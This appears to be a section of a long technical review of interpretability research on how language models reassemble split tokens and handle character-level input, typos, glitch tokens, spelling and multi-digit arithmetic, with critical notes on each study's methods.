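- The patches also changed the model's predictions. The attention patch raised agreement with the unsplit word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, though successful splits reached 60.4%. The MLP patch had a similar effect.

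Most of the attention signal passes through three heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, which is more than the sum of the separate effects and about three-quarters of what patching the whole attention output achieves.

The vectors these heads write point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a small nudge that depends on the first piece and that the MLP then uses to build the word.

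### Does the MLP look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the MLPs store the inner lexicon. They found that MLP outputs in Llama 2 7B often resembled the whole word a few layers before the residual stream did. For words such as "eat" + "ing", they then removed these outputs, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

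Removing MLP outputs also made the model worse at using the word. With country names split in two, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time. This fell to 41% when the researchers removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that the Layer 1 MLP transforms its input continuously and does not work like a dictionary, returning a stored word when the combination of pieces matches a key. They tested this by multiplying the MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 4. They expected an all-or-nothing lookup to produce a jump at some threshold or a plateau. Instead, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output switched off to 0.95 at its normal strength, then declined as they increased the factor further.

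The smooth curve is good evidence that later layers can use the signal without a complete dictionary entry. It is weaker evidence about how the MLP produces that signal, because the researchers scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Adding half of a stored entry to the residual stream could also give an intermediate result. Gradually changing the MLP's *input* would test this more directly.

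The disagreement is also narrower than the word "lexicon" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because several vectors combine to represent a word and the model may retrieve the word in more than one layer. Canonicity is 0.78 without the Layer 1 MLP, which fits this view because other layers must also be helping to join the pieces.

The two studies also differ on timing, probably because they measure different things. Busigin and Pinter find that most of the important processing is done by layer 3, while Kaplan and colleagues find that matches with the input embedding peak around layer 15. Patching tests whether a vector contains enough information for later layers to finish the word. The embedding comparison succeeds only once the vector resembles the whole-word token, which can happen much later.

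### Words in more than two pieces

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with words split into as many as six pieces. One pair was "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in the first piece. They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for two pieces, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six, so most of the extra depth comes with the third piece.

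The middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last. To test this, the researchers replaced the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from a failed run. The middle tokens were identical in both runs, so any damage had to come from information those positions had picked up from the first piece. Replacing all the middle vectors reduced canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

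For longer words, replacing the positions together did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the sum from replacing each one separately. This suggests that if one route fails, the others can partly make up for it. Such backup routes may explain why each piece after the third adds so little depth.

### Twelve models

The division of labour between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers needed to join the pieces varied considerably. The models that needed fewer layers differed from the others mainly in how they represent token positions.

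Models with learned absolute positions add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their score depends on the distance between the tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. The table gives the first layer at which copying the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap.

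| Model | Position method | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces | Layers in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 1 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 2 | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 2 | 4 | 5 | 26 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 | 24, 16 and 32 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 7 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
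| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 7 | 13 | 15 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 | 48 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 | 32 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. The three Pythia models take the same number of layers to join the pieces, although the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. Training data and tokeniser don't seem to explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both and still differ.

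Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token that is. They haven't tested this, and a proper test would need models that differ only in their position method. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby, related tokens, so a complete lack of this preference probably doesn't explain any delay in joining word pieces in its larger versions.

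Models that divide the work in the same way may still combine the pieces differently. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of a word separately through six models and added the resulting vectors. They then tested whether a single linear transformation, fitted on other words, could turn the sums into the vectors of the whole words. This worked well for Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse in both early and late layers. For the two Llama 3 models, it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and poorly after that. But the Llama results improved greatly in the middle layers when both pieces were in the same input, so Llama seems to rely more on the pieces interacting through attention.

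The newest model Busigin and Pinter studied, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, and the largest has 7.1 billion parameters. Their results are therefore limited evidence about today's much larger models.

### Predicting failure from an early layer

If the early layers largely settle whether a word is rebuilt, their vectors should already indicate the outcome. Busigin and Pinter tested this with another linear probe. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the early-layer vectors in each group. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

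d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

Here μ₁ is the average for successful splits and μ₀ is the average for failed ones. A new split gets the score h · d, where h is its vector at the last piece, and a higher score predicts success.

With Layer 2 vectors from Llama 2 7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen successful split higher than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time. A probe trained and tested on split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. A probe trained on isolated words and tested on different words in sentences still reached 0.91. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

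These figures probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice, because the test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. Busigin and Pinter suggest that such a probe could flag tokenisation failures before the model finishes its answer, but they haven't built a system that does this.

### Words without a token of their own

Canonicity can be measured only for words that also have a single-token version. This excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, which tokenisers normally split and for which joining matters most. In ordinary text, a tokeniser with a token for "advanced" would not split the word into "advance" + "d". The experiments therefore show how joining can fail, but not how often it fails for the words people type. Canonicity also compares the model only with itself, so a split word could get a low score even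 if its meaning is usable in a different form.

Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that the tokeniser always splits. They took the vector at each word's last piece and inserted it where a word's embedding would normally go in a new prompt asking the model to repeat that word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B produced the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

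Kaplan and colleagues suggest that those words may be missing from the inner lexicon. But the model was never trained to accept a vector from a middle layer as input, so the test could cause some of the failures. A model might also use a word correctly without forming a single vector from which it can repeat the word.

Busigin and Pinter's experiments cover only English. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used a similar repetition test and found that models join the pieces of split words in several languages, including Gujarati. The models often built up a word in stages. In one example, the tokeniser splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" already represented "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" represented the full name by the fifth.

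This gradual process may matter more in languages whose words break into many pieces. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokeniser uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English. Their examples show that models can join pieces in languages other than English, but not that they do so as reliably in languages with little training data.

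## How far does an uncorrected error travel through the layers?

If the early layers fail to join the pieces of a word, the later layers have to work with the separate pieces. The hardest test is text in which every character is a separate token, because the model then has to rebuild nearly every word in the prompt. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave such text to three instruction-tuned models in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, one model lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 35.8. The researchers then looked inside the models for traces of the whole words.

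### Finding whole words among single characters

At each layer, Yang and colleagues took the vector hⱼ at every character position j and compared it with all the rows of the input embedding table W:

pⱼ = softmax(W hⱼ)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the model's output. The researchers kept the five most probable tokens at each position, pooled them over the whole prompt, and calculated a word recovery score:

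recovery = (canonical tokens found in the pool) / (distinct canonical tokens in the prompt)

Suppose the canonical tokens of a question are "What", " is", " natural", " gas" and "?". If a layer's pool contains four of them, that layer's score is 4/5, or 80%.

Across the three models and four sets of questions, the highest score at any layer ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. Gemma 2 9B recovered most words in its early layers, and its score then stayed high. Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter of the words early and most of the others in a sharp rise in the middle and late layers. Each model's curve was similar for all four sets of questions. Splitting words at random places, without going down to single characters, produced similar curves.

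Long words were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5 7B. For words of five or more characters, the highest score was 82% in Gemma, 72% in Llama and 39% in Qwen.

### Removing the rebuilt words

Finding a word in a vector doesn't establish that the model uses it. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the words and checked whether accuracy fell. If w is the output vector for a word, they changed the vector at each of that word's characters like this:

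hⱼ ← hⱼ − (hⱼ · w) w

When w has length 1, this removes the part of hⱼ in the direction of w and leaves the rest unchanged. They did this at every layer from a chosen starting point to the top of the network.

Removing the words from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, but the damage shrank quickly as the starting layer moved later, until there was hardly any. The clearest example is Llama, where removal did great harm when it began in the early layers, with only a quarter of the words recoverable, and little harm when it began after that share had risen. By then, attention has presumably carried the necessary information from the word to other positions in the prompt.

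The late result is more secure, because starting early also means removing the word at many more layers, so some of the extra damage may come from repetition. The paper reports no control in which the researchers removed an unrelated word's direction to measure how much harm any such removal does. The method also finds words with the input table but removes them with output vectors. Qwen2.5 7B has separate input and output tables, so in that model the researchers removed a different direction from the one they had used to find the word.

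A second intervention blocks attention instead of removing a direction, so the mismatch between the two tables doesn't affect it. For any two characters j and k in the same word, Yang and colleagues set the attention score to minus infinity:

Aⱼₖ ← −∞

This gives the pair an attention weight of zero. The characters of a word can then no longer exchange information directly, although they can still attend to the rest of the prompt. Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy a lot, while starting later reduced it much less. This comparison has the same weakness as the first one, because starting earlier means intervening at more layers. But blocking the attention in only the first five layers still lowered the recovery scores of all three models. This agrees with the patching experiments on split words, where early attention brings information about the first piece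 to the last one.

When the researchers spelled out "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. They then blocked attention among the six letters of "France" to stop the word from forming, and changed nothing else. The probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17, "Berlin" at 0.12 and "Madrid" at 0.07. The model still predicted a city, but it had largely lost the information about which country the question named. An error in one word can therefore lead to a fluent and plausible wrong answer, as it does with "fortawesome".

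### High recovery does not guarantee a good answer

Word recovery does not appear to fully explain why models can read single characters, because the models that recover more words do not consistently lose less accuracy on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Change in points | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
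| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

Qwen recovers the fewest words and loses the least accuracy. Llama recovers considerably more and loses over a third of the questions.

Early scores may be a better basis for comparison than highest scores. Llama reaches its highest score after the layers in which removing words does most of the damage, so many of its words may form too late to help. Its early score of about a quarter fits its poor accuracy better. Yang and colleagues also found that, within a model family, stronger early recovery went with smaller losses. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 24.5 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model, which recovered more words early on, lost 2.3.

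Early recovery doesn't explain the differences between model families. Mistral 7B's recovery curve is broadly similar to Qwen2.5 7B's, yet its accuracy fell by 58.4 points to 25.1%, about the same as guessing among four options. Mistral may rebuild the words and then fail to use them, or the unusual input may disrupt something else, such as its ability to follow the instructions for answering. Both explanations are consistent with the score.

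The percentage recovered also depends on how the researchers decode the vectors. They varied the number of tokens kept at each position from 1 to 20. Keeping more tokens raised the scores but did not change the shape of the curves, so the layer at which recovery begins is a more reliable result than the percentage recovered. In another check, they counted a word only if it appeared at the position of one of its own characters. This lowered the scores slightly but did not change the ranking of the models.

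Neither check tests the larger assumption that a rebuilt word will resemble its input embedding. Qwen has a low score for long words but high accuracy, which suggests that it may represent many of these words in a form that this comparison misses. Separate input and output tables are probably not the whole reason, since the smaller Qwen2.5 models use one table for both and have weaker early recovery. The interventions are good evidence that models need to combine a word's characters early, but the recovery score is much weaker evidence about which of two models has done this better.

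### What remains at the end of the prompt

A model predicts the first token of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. An error earlier in the prompt can affect how the answer begins by changing this vector. Later answer tokens can also draw on earlier positions directly, through attention, so this vector doesn't capture every effect. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how much the vector changes in OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers have released checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pre-training).

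The researchers took prompts from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and gave each token of the task text a 50% chance of being split into smaller tokens. For each retokenised prompt, they calculated the displacement of the vector at the last token:

x = h(retokenised) − h(canonical)

Both vectors come from the same layer. The researchers averaged x over many retokenisations and measured the length of the average, which is large when different splits push the vector in the same direction. They also calculated the variance, which is large when the splits push it in different directions.

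Both values fell considerably during pre-training, though neither reached zero. The model therefore learned to treat different splits of a text more similarly, even though its training used only canonical tokenisation. But at the last measured state, which the paper calls layer 32, the average displacement grew during training.

This could mean that the end of the network amplifies differences that earlier layers have reduced. However, Jain and colleagues state that layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by an RMSnorm, a rescaling step with the formula

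yᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / r, where r = √((h₁² + … + h_D²) / D)

Here D is the number of entries in the vector, r is their typical size, and gᵢ is a learned multiplier called the gain. The step handles each position separately, so it can't bring in any further information about how the prompt was split. If r is about the same for both versions of the prompt, the difference between them changes as follows:

difference after ≈ gᵢ × (difference before) / r

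Suppose that during training the difference before rescaling falls from 10 to 8, while r falls from 5 to 2 and all gains stay at 1. The difference after rescaling then rises from 10/5 = 2 to 8/2 = 4. A displacement can therefore shrink at layer 31 while growing at layer 32, even if no late layer creates a new difference. If only an RMSnorm separates the two states, rescaling must explain this.

The growth could still reflect a real effect on the model's output. In the example, the difference has become a larger share of the rescaled vector, which the model uses to calculate its next-token scores, so the two versions of the prompt would differ more in what determines those scores. But if the growth came from larger gains, the whole vector would have grown along with the difference, and the two versions could be as similar as before. Dividing the displacement by the length of the vector would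 help to separate these cases, but Jain and colleagues report absolute distances. For the same reason, some of the decline in earlier layers could come from a change in the overall size of the vectors.

The researchers repeated the measurement with typos, made by doubling letters or replacing them with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. The average displacement followed the same pattern, growing only at the last state. A lasting difference is easier to justify for typos because a typo, unlike retokenisation, changes the text and can change its meaning. Some of the displacement may reflect the greater length of a retokenised prompt, which places its last token further from the beginning.

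A separate experiment tested how much usable information survives retokenisation. Jain and colleagues measured OLMo-2-7B's surprisal on the canonical tokens of 50 Wikipedia passages. Surprisal is −log p for the correct token, the same quantity as the training loss. It averaged about 2.5 per token without any context, but fell to about 0.06 when a fully retokenised copy of the passage came first, with a statement that the two texts were identical. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from e^−2.5, or 8%, to e^−0.06, or 94%.

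The model could therefore match almost all of the oddly split text to its normal form. But copying a passage is easier than answering a question about it, so the test doesn't show that the model understood both versions equally well.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Even if the model joins the pieces of a mistyped word correctly, the result is still misspelled. The model also has to work out which word the writer meant, and the rest of the sentence can help. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that recover the intended word in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

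The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that a model could solve when they contained no typos. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most for the answer, turning "young" into "youneg", for instance.

A typo usually changes the number of tokens as well as the spelling. "Young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues also split the correct word into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung". They gave each neuron in the MLPs a score:

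typo score = activity with typos − max(activity with clean text, activity with split text)

A high score means the neuron responds to the misspelling itself, not merely to an unusual split. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. This suggests that typos still affect the network well after the early layers have joined the pieces of ordinary split words.

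If these neurons repaired typos, switching them off should mainly harm performance on misspelled text. The table shows accuracy for six of the ten models, with all neurons working and with the typo neurons switched off.

| Model | Clean text, all neurons | Clean text, typo neurons off | One typo, all neurons | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
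| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 84% | 92% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 93% | 96% | 85% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons usually lowered scores by no more than three points, so the typo neurons clearly matter. But they matter for correctly spelled text too. Switching them off lowered scores more with a typo than without one in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons probably also help with grammar and word structure in general.

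Some typo neurons may not help with typos. The researchers compared 100 prompts that Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In all three sizes of the model, successful prompts activated more typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions, failed prompts activated more of them in the earliest layers. A strong early response may therefore indicate damage, while repair seems to depend more on the layers just above, where the model can draw on the wider context. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a neuron that corrects a typo from one that the typo disturbs.

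The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker. When the prompt contained a typo, the heads that changed most tended to spread their attention more widely, which would make sense if they were gathering information from the context. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off these "typo heads" reduced accuracy less than switching off random heads. In the 27-billion-parameter version, accuracy with one typo fell from 95% to 67% without the typo heads and to 33% without the random ones. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy fell more without the typo heads (from 86% to 75%) than without the random ones (to 80%). The researchers ran each experiment only once, so an unlucky choice of random heads could have affected these comparisons.

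### Glitch tokens in the late layers

A misspelled word still contains most of its letters, and an oddly split word contains all of them, but a glitch token may give the network much less information. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, compared a model's internal activity when processing glitch tokens and normal ones. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to repeat each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and classed the 6,425 that it failed to repeat exactly as glitch tokens. They recorded attention weights and MLP activations for these tokens and an equal number of normal ones.

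Attention weights mostly stayed low and followed a smooth distribution for normal tokens, but their distribution was irregular for glitch tokens. When the researchers reduced the MLP activations to two dimensions, those of normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered. Two other models showed similar contrasts. In Qwen-7B, most attention weights lay between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but were concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

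In Llama 2, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, the last part of the network. Zhang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. But these results are correlations, and other explanations are possible. Glitch tokens are probably rarer than normal tokens on average, and rare tokens that the model repeats correctly might produce the same patterns. The late layers also prepare the next word of the answer, so if the model is about to give a wrong answer, its activations there will differ from those behind a correct one, wherever the error began.

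The same study provides some causal evidence that late activations help determine whether the model fails. When the researchers pushed MLP activations in selected late layers towards their normal range, five models could then repeat an average of 50% of their glitch tokens. The correction used the same adjustment factors for every glitch token in a model, so it could not have supplied the identity of the token to repeat. For the repaired tokens, that information must already have been somewhere in the network. This makes it unlikely that all 6,425 of Llama 2's glitch tokens had empty or interchangeable embeddings.

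It is still unclear at which layer the processing of a glitch token goes wrong. Finding it would require patching the token's vectors layer by layer, as Busigin and Pinter did for split words, and no published study appears to have done this. There is better evidence that the problem enters at tokenisation. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of glitch tokens in ten models by retokenising them, without changing the network. In those cases, the layers could process the text correctly once it was tokenised differently, but they couldn't compensate for the original token.

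Errors thus seem to disappear earlier when more of the word reaches the network. Models can recover from an unusual split in the early layers because all the letters are present, although Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B still fail on many questions written in single characters. Typos involve the middle and sometimes the late layers, because the model needs context to work out the intended word. Glitch tokens are the most likely to disturb the network all the way to the output, because their embeddings lack spelling or meaning and the neighbouring tokens don't supply it.

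## Do longer pre-training and larger models remove the errors?

During pre-training, OLMo-2-7B came to process different token splits of the same text more similarly, although its training data contained only the canonical split. Ordinary training can therefore reduce tokenisation errors. The size of the reduction differs between errors involving the letters in a token, the digits in a number, misspelled words and rare tokens.

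### How a model learns letters it never sees

When a word is a single token, the model receives one number and no letters. But the same word often appears in other forms that the tokeniser splits. For a version of Mistral 7B, for example, "Hollywood" is one token, while "hollywood" becomes "hol", "ly" and "wood" (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Words, Broken Performance*).

Suppose "Hollywood" appears in an article and "hollywood" in a reader's comment below it. After "hol", the model can predict "ly" more confidently if it has learned how the token "Hollywood" is spelled. It could memorise this one pair, but capitals, plurals, typos and hyphens create such variants for thousands of words. Learning which letters each token contains helps with all of them, so training on next-token prediction encourages a model to learn spelling.

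Two studies from 2022 found that language models learn some spelling during training. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probes did much better than chance. They suggested that models learn this partly because tokenisers split related words in different ways. Itzhak and Levy trained a small model to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. It spelled some tokens exactly and got many others partly right. These results show that the embeddings contain information about letters, but they don't show that a model can use it to answer a question.

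Researchers are still working out where language models get character-level information. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) alter the training text and the tokeniser and compare the resulting models with normally trained ones.

### Why spelling skills appear late

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that ordinary text contains very little information about spelling. They measure this as the mutual information between a word's letters C and the surrounding text X:

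I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

E is the average over the text. If the context contains no information about the letters, p(x, c) equals p(x) p(c), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. People seldom write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. Cosma and colleagues therefore expect the mutual information to be near zero, which would make spelling slow to learn.

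To observe learning, they trained models with 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks, 7 about words and 12 about letters. One task was to remove a letter from a sentence, so that "Strawberries are red" without "r" becomes "Stawbeies ae ed". The vocabularies had between 256 and 32,768 entries, and within each vocabulary all multi-character tokens had the same length.

The letter skills appeared suddenly and late in training, and a larger vocabulary delayed them further. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added at random. The network starts as small, separate clusters, and most of them join quickly once the links pass a certain density. In their account, the links are learned associations between tokens and letters, and the skills appear once the model has learned enough of these associations.

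A larger vocabulary requires more links and provides less practice with each token. The researchers chose words at random with equal probability, so a given word occurred roughly 128 times less often with the largest vocabulary than with the smallest. When they added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters, the skills appeared early at every vocabulary size. This supports the view that missing letter information causes the delay.

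The models were tiny and trained directly on the tasks, so the results don't indicate when a large language model should learn to spell. They do suggest that longer training helps and that the growth of vocabularies since GPT-2 makes spelling harder to learn.

Larger models also spell better. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could repeat 10,293 tokens that it misspelled or whose characters it miscounted. The 70-billion-parameter version had 5,829 such tokens, 43% fewer.

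Leading models still made spelling mistakes in late 2025. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which such models count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but fail on slight variants. Gemini, for example, failed on a misspelling with an extra "r" and a distracting remark in parentheses. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question. If they did, a correct answer to it would reveal little about spelling in general. The failures shown are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

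*CharBench* (2025), a broader test, asks models to count letters and find their positions in words. Accuracy averaged 50.3% across models of various sizes. But the tokenisation properties it examined did not play a significant role in performance, and other properties correlated with it more strongly. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from weak counting, even when the model knows the letters. Hou, Hu and Zhang point out in *SubTokenTest* that practical tasks such as reading text-based maps and tables depend on the same character-level skills.

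For spelling, then, scale helps considerably, but it had not solved the problem in the models of 2025.

### Long numbers

Numbers are harder to learn than words in one respect, because the value of a digit token depends on how many digits follow it. GPT-5's tokeniser, like Llama 3.1's, groups digits in threes from the left, so a number can end in a group of one or two digits. The table shows how the value of the token "238" changes as a number gets longer.

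| Number | Tokens | Value of "238" |
|---|---|---|
| 471238 | 471, 238 | 238 |
| 4712385 | 471, 238, 5 | 2,380 |
| 47123856 | 471, 238, 56 | 23,800 |
| 471238569 | 471, 238, 569 | 238,000 |

In the sum 4712385 + 2946078, the tokeniser splits the numbers into "471", "238", "5" and "294", "607", "8". The last groups give 5 + 8 = 13, so the model must write 3 and carry 1. The middle groups give 238 + 607 + 1 = 846, and the first groups give 471 + 294 = 765, so the answer is 7658463. In the last group a carry occurs at 10, but in the other two it occurs at 1,000. With six-digit or nine-digit numbers, every group would carry at 1,000.

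If the model lines up the columns wrongly, shifting the first number one place to the left, it calculates 47123850 + 2946078 = 50069928 instead. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) calls this misalignment, and counts an error as such if at least the first six digits of the answer match a sum in which one number is shifted by up to ten places.

They tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told the models to write only the answer. Larger models generally did better, but every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version sometimes failed to use the code or copied its result incorrectly.

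Most of GPT-5's errors were misalignment errors. When the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, these errors were less frequent and the model was significantly more accurate. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o is known to group digits in threes, and Bie and colleagues inferred the same for Claude from how its token count rises with the length of a number. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, did not show the pattern.

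The size of the shift also matched the tokenisers. When the models misaligned two numbers, they most often did so by one token, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models.

Models that give each digit its own token tended to make more misalignment errors overall than models that don't. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model track its position in a number, but that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels part of that benefit. A 60-digit number takes 20 tokens in groups of three and 60 as single digits, so a model that uses single digits has more positions to track. The models also differ in training and architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

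Other addition errors have little to do with tokenisation. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved carrying in borderline cases. Either it carried when a column added up to 9, or it failed to carry when the column added up to 10. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Around 20% of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit problem has about 15. With a 2% error rate per borderline column, the model would get all 15 right about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). The formula fitted the observed errors of several models fairly well. It also explains why better training may not make long additions reliable, since even a small error rate adds up over many columns.

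The pattern at multiples of three is good evidence that tokenisation errors in arithmetic persisted in large models of 2025. Zheng and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 that regrouping the digits can reduce these errors without further training, but no grouping of digits would remove the carrying errors.

### Misspellings and unusual formatting

Existing models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of tokenisation. *TokSuite* therefore trains 14 models that differ only in their tokeniser. Each has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The models have the same architecture, draw on the same training text and start from the same random values, including the embeddings of any tokens they share.

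The researchers then tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and on altered versions of them. There are about 5,000 questions in five languages. They measured how much of its original accuracy a model lost:

relative drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the relative drop is 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%.

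The average drop ranged from 17% for the TokenMonster tokeniser to 27% for Mistral's Tekken, with the other 12 tokenisers between 22% and 26%. Much of this range could be chance. When the researchers trained the model with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser from three different random starting points, its average drop varied from 24% to 27%. The exact ranking of the 12 tokenisers in the middle therefore means little, but TokenMonster's result is far enough from the rest to be credible.

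TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, built from English text alone. The researchers think it does well because it represents a word in much the same way wherever it occurs, whereas many other tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. However, the TokenMonster model had the lowest accuracy on clean questions. In English, noise such as typos and scanning errors reduced its accuracy by a tenth, from 88% to about 79%. The model with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser lost 15% of its accuracy but still answered more of the noisy questions correctly, because it fell from 100% to 85%.

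Some individual cases show how small a change can cause a failure:

- Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models fail. Both words exist as single tokens, so unusual splitting is not the cause here. The models have to work out from the context that "weak" is a mistake.
- All the models recognised m^3 as a unit of volume. With dollar signs around it, as in the typesetting system LaTeX, 8 succeeded. When the researchers also put the 3 in braces, only 2 did.
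- Moving one space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) gives "güns ayısı", which the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Noise generally did more damage in the other languages than in English, with average drops of 21% and 15%.

To test the effect of size, the researchers trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser at three scales. The table gives accuracy on clean questions, followed by relative drops.

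| | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Drop from English spelling and grammar errors | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Drop from English noise | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Drop from non-English noise | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| Drop from LaTeX formatting | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Drop from decorative Unicode characters | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| Average drop, all categories | 26% | 26% | 22% |

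The researchers conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size. The average supports this, but it hides a clear improvement on typos and other noise. In English, the drop from noise more than halves between the smallest and largest model. Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, do just as much damage at every size. The tokeniser of a model called XGLM converts most of them to ordinary letters before splitting the text, and its drop is only 11%. The conversion loses the original styling, but it fixes an error that larger models did not. (The partial token problem is another that doesn't shrink with scale.)

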